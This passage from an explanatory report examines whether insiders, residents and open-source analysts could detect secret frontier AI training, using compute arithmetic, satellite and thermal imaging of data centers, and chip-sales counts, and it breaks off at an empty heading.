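# Can Citizens and Insiders Detect Secret Training of Frontier AI Models?

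## What would have to be detected

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially extends one. Thousands of specialized chips process huge amounts of text, images or practice problems for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. The chips are together in data centers, buildings with large supplies of electricity and cooling. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP (the total number of floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

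Researchers and some governments want to limit the largest training runs, or at least make developers declare them, because they expect those runs to produce the most dangerous systems. Such a rule would do little if a company or a state could train in secret. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would do much of the checking, but other people might help. Employees could report secret training, residents could notice a new building, and researchers could study satellite images and public records. How much these people could detect depends first on the size of what they would have to find.

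Proposed limits nearly always take the form of a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer must declare a training run, get a license for it or not carry it out at all. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, thresholds are appealing because frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of today's) needs huge amounts of computing, and chips are easier to monitor than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects that fill buildings, inspectors can count them, and only a few companies own enough of them.

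The threshold is a stand-in for capability, which is what people worry about. Algorithms improve, so a run of fixed size yields a better model every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede this about their own limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also matters which computing is counted. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing behind AI, includes only the final run in "training compute", not the experiments before it. By that measure GPT-5 was a smaller project than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more computing to develop GPT-5.

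### From a threshold to a building

Developers now use many different chips, so analysts usually convert their computing capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts chips by their rated speed at 8-bit precision, where each number takes up eight binary digits. The H100's rated speed at that precision is 1,979 teraFLOP (1,979 × 10¹² operations) per second. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so an H100 runs at about 989 teraFLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

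No run reaches the rated speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. With a utilization of 40%, a typical working assumption, one H100 at 16-bit precision gets through

0.4 × 989 × 10¹² × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29 days on 100,000 chips, or 293 days on 10,000.

According to Epoch AI, an H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, or 1,453 watts with networking and other equipment. One hundred thousand chips therefore need about 130 MW for the servers alone, roughly as much as 130,000 American homes use. Ten thousand chips need about 13 MW, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) rounds down to 10 MW. Cooling requires additional power in both cases.

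| Size of run | 1,000 H100s (1.3 MW) | 10,000 H100s (10–13 MW) | 100,000 H100s (130 MW) | 1 million H100s (1.3 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 293 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 293 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 293 days | 29 days |

A violator can use fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates, however, that runs longer than about nine months stop making sense, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who starts later will finish with a better model. The 293-day cases are slightly longer than that. But the estimate assumes a developer who is free to wait and buy better hardware. Someone with a fixed stock of illicit chips and no hope of more gives up much less by running them for two years, so nine months is a useful guide to ordinary commercial training but not a reliable limit on how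 long a violator would train.

The table also assumes H100s, which make a run easier to detect than newer chips would. By Epoch AI's figures, an Nvidia GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents and draws about 2,090 watts with its surrounding equipment. That is a little over half the power an H100 uses for the same amount of computing. Training at 8-bit precision also halves the chip-days. With both changes, the 293-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 2,000 chips and 4 MW, compared with 10,000 chips and 14.5 MW on H100s at 16 bits, including surrounding equipment.

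### How large the largest runs are

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure is best read as a lower bound on the largest run to date. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it came from the company's largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reported that the chips were from the Grace Blackwell line.

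A chip count allows a rough estimate of total FLOP. If these were GB200s, 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. If the run lasted ninety days, which is a guess, it would have used about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, or twice that at 8-bit. The long-run trend suggests a larger figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and growth at that pace from Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, February 2025) would have passed 8 × 10²⁷ by now. But Grok 4 was barely larger than Grok 3, so Grok 3 may have been ahead of the trend. A figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for the frontier at the end of 2026 seems reasonable, though it could be off by a factor of several, and the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower.

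Models below the frontier are more numerous. Epoch AI counted 33 published models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 and expected about 30 above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. It could not tell whether another 22 models were above or below 10²⁵. Where it had to infer a run's size from the model's test scores, it checked the method on runs of known size and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. Developers had announced all of these models, whereas a secret run would provide no test scores to work from.

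### Rules in force and rules on paper

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest existing duty to notify. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The duty has applied since August 2025. It does not prohibit training above the threshold, and it applies to companies that bring models to the European market, so a laboratory elsewhere that trains a model and keeps it to itself does not have to notify the Commission.

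In the United States, an October 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold, but it covers safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers, and does not require advance notice of a training run.

No binding international agreement limits AI training as of December 2026, so the international violation that anyone would have to detect is still hypothetical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a notification system, but only as an idea under discussion. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run, and the companies that rent out computing would check for that notice before granting access. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

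Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements or ways to verify them, and found that four include a numerical threshold: the treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below applies the H100 arithmetic to each ban.

| Proposal (all 2025) | Ban above | License or monitoring above | H100s that reach the ban in 293 days |
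|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100 (0.13 MW) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | 1,000 (1.3 MW) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 (130 MW) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 (130 MW) |

The thousandfold spread in the last column matters more to an outside observer than anything else in the texts, because a site with 100,000 H100s would be large and conspicuous, while 100 would fit in a shipping container.

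Three of the four proposals also limit hardware directly, which changes what has to be detected. Miotti and colleagues would forbid any facility faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that speed and 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about eight years. To break their training limit in a reasonable time, a developer would therefore first have to break the facility limit, and a facility is easier to spot than a computation. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher and protects much less, since a site at the cap could finish the forbidden run in about 290 days. Scher and colleagues go furthest and would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach their ban, but only 18 days to pass the 10²² FLOP line where approval becomes compulsory, and they would draw about 20 kilowatts, too little for residents or satellites to notice.

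### Three ways to break a limit

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations that a verifier must be able to catch: unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the undeclared use of known data centers as one problem, and hidden data centers or large decentralized collections of chips as another. The last two are also worth separating, because a hidden building and a scattered network leave very different traces.

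A hidden facility is a computing site whose existence or purpose its owner conceals. Building it, powering it and filling it with chips takes time. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build. A 13 MW site should take less time, but outsiders would still have months to notice construction, power lines or deliveries before any forbidden training began.

An undeclared run in a known facility gives no such warning time, because everyone already knows the building is there and expects it to be hot, loud and busy. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days on the assumptions used above. Even a year ago, a single site could fit more than twenty runs the size of GPT-4's into a month, as Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center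 can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each of those runs would have crossed the European threshold. A developer may also declare a run and lie about its contents, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate matter. Catching that lie requires access to the models, data and code, which people outside the building rarely have.

The remaining option is to spread one run over many small sites that exchange results over a network. The 293-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP could in principle use a hundred sites with a hundred H100s each. Each site would draw about 130 kilowatts, an ordinary load for a commercial building, and might be legal on its own. Slow connections between the sites would waste some of the computing, so the run would need more chips than this.

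### Who might notice

Official verification relies on inspectors, who have a right of access under an agreement, and on intelligence agencies, which use a state's own tools, such as spy satellites and signals interception. Arms-control texts call these tools national technical means, and they work without the other side's help. People outside both groups can contribute to what arms controllers call societal verification, an idea they have discussed since the early nuclear age.

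The people who might detect secret training fall into three groups. Insiders know something non-public through their work. They include the engineer who starts the run, but also the electrician, the chip supplier and the clerk at the power company. Members of the public, especially residents near a site, know only what they can see and hear from outside it. Open-source analysts draw conclusions from material that anyone may legally obtain, such as commercial satellite images, building permits, trade data and job advertisements. Wasil and colleagues count both local residents and employees as potential whistleblowers, but a neighbor who hears cooling fans has a different kind of knowledge from a technician who has read the job schedule, and usually has much less to lose by talking.

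Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs among six layers of verification that could each, if fully built, confirm compliance independently. They call such programs simple and ready to use, with the large reservation that success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. They treat satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements. Part of the reason is that a satellite image can reveal a building but not what its chips are computing. Two buildings with the same chips and power draw look identical from above, even if one is used to answer customers' questions and the other to train a forbidden model.

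Wasil and colleagues want warnings that are reliable and arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. The useful measure of any channel is therefore its detection probability, which is the chance that it would reveal a violation of a given size within a given time if there were one. An employee who speaks up six months into a 293-day run on 10,000 chips would be in time to stop it, but at a site with 100,000 chips the model would already have been finished for five months.

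## What satellites, heat and neighbors reveal about a data center

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. A data center with 100 MW of computing equipment therefore has to remove about 100 MW of heat, and most of the cooling equipment is outdoors. Outsiders can count this equipment and estimate how much computing the building could hold. Epoch AI does this for a public database of AI data centers, and it publishes its formulas, its margins of error and some of its mistakes. Its work is the best available guide to what an analyst without special access can learn.

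### From a news story to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers usually learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases before looking for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked over images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data center already identified in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

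The United States has no public list of planned data centers, and developers often operate behind holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. The energy data firm Cleanview still found more than 500 planned sites, as it explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

Buying commercial satellite images of a whole country would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts their price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, a single pass over Texas would cost about $10 million. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show cleared land and new buildings, but each pixel is ten meters across, which is too coarse for counting fans. Analysts use the free images to narrow down the location, then buy sharper ones of a few places.

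They look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation in the sharp images. Cooling units are boxes topped with fans, and they sit on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators are plain boxes in neat rows beside the building. A warehouse may be just as large, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges. Permits can provide some details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often lists how many generators the owner plans to install and how powerful they are. Owners used to buy enough backup power to cover the whole site, but at the largest AI data centers they increasingly don't, so a permit can make a site look smaller than it is.

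The next step is to turn the cooling equipment into megawatts. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these figures, the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the towers'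 capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The last step, from megawatts to chips, relies more on inference:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

Images don't show which chips are inside, so unless the owner has disclosed them, Epoch AI infers the type from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. By the power figures given earlier, 100 MW is enough for about 69,000 H100s, or for 48,000 GB200s that do the work of 121,000 H100s. Mistaking one generation for the next therefore changes the estimate of computing power by a factor of almost 1.8.

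In theory, a cooling unit's capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but the power estimates have been closer than that in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It had tuned the model on the same data, though, so this range overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch AI's more cautious analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

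Misreading the equipment causes large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A twofold error would have been harder to notice, so they prefer sites with several independent sources. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

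### How much of the world this covers

The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A year later, it lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Epoch AI estimates the database's coverage as of December 3, 2026 at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

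The 46% figure is not a detection probability. Most of the missing half is probably not well hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and only recently began to search seriously outside the United States. It also acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that data centers below 100 MW could together provide a lot of computing power. Epoch AI is a small nonprofit and tripled its coverage in thirteen months, so a larger effort could presumably find much more. But none of the companies in the database had to hide a treaty violation. They were mostly trying to impress investors and customers, or at worst to keep information from competitors.

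### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI applied the method to one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power for their size as ordinary ones, so they need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the north zone, whose buildings have far fewer cooling towers than the others. That left four apparently finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

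A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, looks for signs of operation in satellite images. One image shows what seems to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have colored ghost images, because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. These signs suggest that three buildings were running. The entry also counts only about 76% of each building's capacity, because that is the reported share of racks in use in the area. That leaves 170 MW in operation, or 216 MW with the fourth building, which Epoch AI expects to open this month.

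Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. Their total was 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the campus has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% using the earlier figure of 1.5 million. The top of the interval is almost four times the bottom, so the estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2, but not to show whether a site complied with a cap of, for example, 100,000 H100-equivalents.

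Horinger draws 170 MW, 18% of the 946 MW that Colossus 2 draws, and the gap in computing capacity is even larger. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. Export controls that keep a country on less efficient chips also make its data centers easier to see, because the same training run needs more power and cooling.

Observers had about twenty months of warning at Horinger, where land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. They could tell only roughly when computing began. The next building was not fully operational in a satellite image from March 2026 but was running in one from May. Another was unfinished in May and running in August. Either could have been in use for weeks before an image showed it, and 81,000 H100-equivalents can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

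None of this was secret. Officials held a ceremony when the land clearing began, and a local government notice helped Epoch AI date the fourth building.

### When the images contradict the owner

In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and would open it by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists checked this against satellite images. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the groundwork. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the opening date was also wrong. In the same April statement, the company moved completion of the first phase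 to December 2026.

Khazna was exaggerating its progress, whereas a violator would play it down, but the same comparison would expose either. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, is less encouraging. It shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but an observer could not have known from it that a data center was coming, so the images became informative only after Khazna had said what it was building.

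At xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, Tennessee, analysts could combine images with statements from the local utility. The utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A later image showed a third about as large as the 150 MW one, so analysts could infer that it had the same capacity, and the utility's plans matched that estimate. Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for the site, and the published figure was 300 MW. Such a range easily distinguishes a frontier training site from a 20 MW one, but people could still dispute whether a site exceeded a size limit.

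### Turbines, noise and thermal cameras

xAI was also generating electricity on the Memphis site with gas turbines, and outsiders learned how many only by flying over it. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) announced the result of a flight in March 2025: 35 turbines, far more than the public had known about or the company had sought permits for. Local officials maintained that only 15 were operating, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). Ordinary photographs could not settle that, because a turbine looks much the same on or off. So in April the center sent up a photographer in an airplane with a handheld thermal camera, as Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* recounts. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, Gas Outlook reported.

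Accounts differ on what xAI was allowed to do at the time. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, while the law center says it had no permits. After the complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July the county approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

Residents and campaigners had caught a powerful company breaking environmental rules, and it changed its behavior. The case seems less encouraging about whether such people could catch secret training in time. Colossus had been running since June 2024, and it took nine months for anyone outside the company to get a full count of the turbines. By then xAI had already released Grok 3, which it trained there.

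Reporters have since used thermal cameras too. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used drone footage to document xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had clarified on January 15, 2026 that such turbines need permits, and at least 15 were still running nearly two weeks later, according to DroneXL (2026).

DataOne is building a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, that will supply computing to Microsoft. For *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*, Simon (2026) filmed the site with a thermal drone in August and found at least 45 of its 62 gas generators running, none of which had a permit. Maintenance logs suggest that the first generator started in October 2025. Residents complained for months about a constant hum, and some had sued over the noise by May 2026, but state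 inspectors noticed the generators only on July 29. A data company's thermal footage from late June already appears to show 25 of them running.

Neighbors have an advantage over satellites because they are always there and can listen for free. But the people of Vineland knew the building was a data center, and they were complaining about noise. People who hear a hum from an unmarked industrial building have no obvious reason to think of AI.

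Thermal images can also show that a building is idle. SynMax, which sells such surveys, flew a drone over a 50 MW building at Vineland with a reported startup date of October 2025. The roof was uniformly cold, although all the cooling equipment was in place and an analyst counting units would have credited the building with its full capacity. Even a working data center typically uses an average of 60–80% of its power capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. A count of cooling units therefore gives an upper limit on a site's power use, and a thermal image gives some idea of whether the site is near that limit.

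So far, the revealing thermal images have come from aircraft and drones, which a hostile government can keep out of its airspace. Satellites may partly solve this problem. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite that went into orbit in March 2026 and can resolve details of 3.5 meters. That resolution is probably sharp enough to tell a hot data hall from a cold one, though it is coarse for counting generators. The federation lists this use of satellites as a subject for future research, so how well it works on data centers is still unknown.

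### How the signs fade with size

All these sites are enormous. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what would still be visible at smaller scales if the owner made no effort to hide. The table combines their analysis with the features that Epoch AI looks for at the largest sites. The power figures are for H100s and exclude cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from above | What else looks similar |
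|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large halls, long rows of cooling units and generators, usually a substation | Little, once an analyst has a sharp image |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Other data centers and some industrial plants |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings |

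Detecting a data center from its cooling equipment becomes much harder as its size falls from 10,000 H100s to 1,000. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but produce as much heat as a far larger building normally would. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1 MW, the owner can buy the kind of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets use, and at 100 kW, the kind of air conditioner found on 43% of American commercial buildings. A drone's sharper view does not help much if the cooling equipment is ordinary.

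### Where the 10 MW limit comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW and may fail below that. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single open analysis, a satellite image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four misses are very little evidence. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The economics of cooling towers make a limit of around 5 to 10 MW plausible but do not prove it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites.

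The 10 MW figure may also be too optimistic. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, which probably draw more than 10 MW. Epoch AI recognizes these buildings partly because Amazon keeps using the same design, and a violator would have no reason to use a recognizable one. False alarms are another problem. In a country with a million buildings of plausible size, a classifier that finds every large data center but wrongly flags one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads to check.

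Recognizing a data center in an image is much easier than finding one in a whole country, and Clymer's result is about recognition. Practitioners' experience suggests that a site has to be larger to be found. Epoch AI expects to miss many data centers below 100 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably pick out even the largest ones without some prior idea of where they are. With today's methods, 10 MW is a fair estimate of the smallest site an analyst can confirm after a tip. Without a tip, a site several times larger could go unnoticed for a long time, at least outside the places researchers already watch.

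Even if the 10 MW limit is right, a site below it can do more training every year. Ten megawatts can power about 4,800 GB200s, which could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 293 days at 8-bit precision. Satellites could therefore help enforce the ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose, because a violator using these chips would need more than 40 MW to finish in that time. Satellites would be nearly useless for enforcing the two stricter proposals, with limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP, because a violator could exceed those limits at a site too small to recognize.

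### What electricity records add

A data center draws power steadily around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Someone with access to a utility's records could look for this pattern, which may reveal a data center that looks like a warehouse in satellite images. Checking both the records and the images narrows the list of suspected sites more than checking either alone.

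Facilities that have nothing to do with AI show the same pattern. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of hundreds of megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. At 1 MW the candidates include cold-storage warehouses, large hotels and hospitals, and at 100 kW there are millions of candidates.

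The records are also mostly out of reach for ordinary citizens, who usually see only what a utility or grid operator chooses to publish, as in Memphis. Utility staff see far more, but they are seeing less over time because data centers increasingly generate their own power, which never shows up on a utility's meters. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity for this purpose, enough for 65% of American homes. But large gas plants are hot and loud and normally need air quality permits, and these signs exposed xAI and DataOne.

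### If the owner is hiding

Deliberate concealment weakens all of these methods, and nobody has published a good measurement of how much. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They say that the question has had too little study and that their uncertainty is large. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They expect a well-hidden data center whose operators keep secrets well to be hard to detect with such images.

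Every data center described here belonged to a company that had announced it or at least could not expect to keep it quiet. These cases show that outsiders can measure a large site well once they know where it is, but they provide almost no evidence about how often outsiders would find a site whose owner had planned from the start to hide it. The public record cannot settle that question because it includes only the sites that somebody found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward, partly because covert data centers may be hard to detect.

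## Counting chips and following the paper trail

AI chips are easier to hide than to make. A few companies produce nearly all of them and report their sales, so outsiders can estimate how many exist. Subtracting the chips whose owners they know gives a rough limit on how many anyone could be hiding, whether in one building or in a thousand.

### Who makes the chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a factory for frontier chips covertly today, because such a factory is so large and complex.

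Chips are harder to count in China because Huawei can get them from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose output outsiders can only estimate. If the Chinese government wanted an unrecorded stock of chips, it could start with SMIC's, without smuggling any.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a count of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news stories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the chips among the companies that bought them, mostly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The figures can include chips that are not yet running, because a vendor may record a sale when the hardware reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before a data center switches it on.

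### A million missing chips

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how much computing could be hidden. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for", though this figure is their judgment rather than a calculation.

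The world's stock of AI chips keeps growing. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and its later figures imply about 22 million at the end of 2025. Its data center database suggests there are more today. If the 15.7 GW at the listed sites is 46% of world capacity, the world has about 34 GW, enough for 23 to 41 million H100-equivalents depending on the mix of chips. If investigators still could not locate one chip in twenty, between one and two million H100-equivalents would now be unaccounted for.

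A million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. If they were H100s, they would draw more power than Colossus 2 does, so an owner would have to divide them among many sites to hide them. But 100,000 could break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP within 293 days. To rule that out by counting alone, investigators would have to account for 99.5% of the 20.2 million chips. For a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to account for all but about 1,000.

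No public count is that accurate. A 5% error in the total would add or remove a million chips, as many as the whole remainder. Estimates for China show how large the errors may be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two independent estimates of around 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million at the end of 2025. Some of the difference may come from different dates.

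The number of hidden chips could also exceed a million, because tracing a chip to its owner does not show where the chip is or who is using it. A company with 200,000 recorded chips could move 50,000 of them to a secret site, and all 200,000 would still count as traced. But many of the untraced chips probably belong to universities and small cloud companies with nothing to hide. The count is therefore a better estimate of how much computing could be missing than of how much anyone has hidden.

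### How much could China divert?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has tried to estimate how much a determined government could take. In July 2026, it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan relies on a deal between the United States and China to move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both could inspect.

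Its supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the supplement puts the chance that the true figure lies outside it at one in five. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It leaves out the chance that someone finds the project once it is running. The supplement acknowledges substantial uncertainty, and members of the team that wrote it had different intuitions.

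*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of chips. It explains that most chips are in enormous data centers, that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others, and that auditors in the factories would track new ones.

A share of 0.1% to 1.4% of 20.2 million chips is about 20,000 to 280,000 chips, and even the low end could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in five months. In the plan's scenario, there are about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so the same share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The low end could then complete 10²⁷ FLOP in five months, and the high end in ten days.

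The AI Futures Project can accept this because it is worried about a race, so it compares the secret project's computing with everyone else's. It calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This reasoning won't reassure anyone who thinks that any model trained above 10²⁷ FLOP is dangerous in itself. For them, the absolute number of chips matters, and the same percentage permits more violations every year.

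The estimate also depends on institutions that nobody has built. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that both governments would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He notes that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The 98.5% is a forecast of what two cooperating governments could do with full access to company records, and private researchers have far less access.

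### What investigators have found

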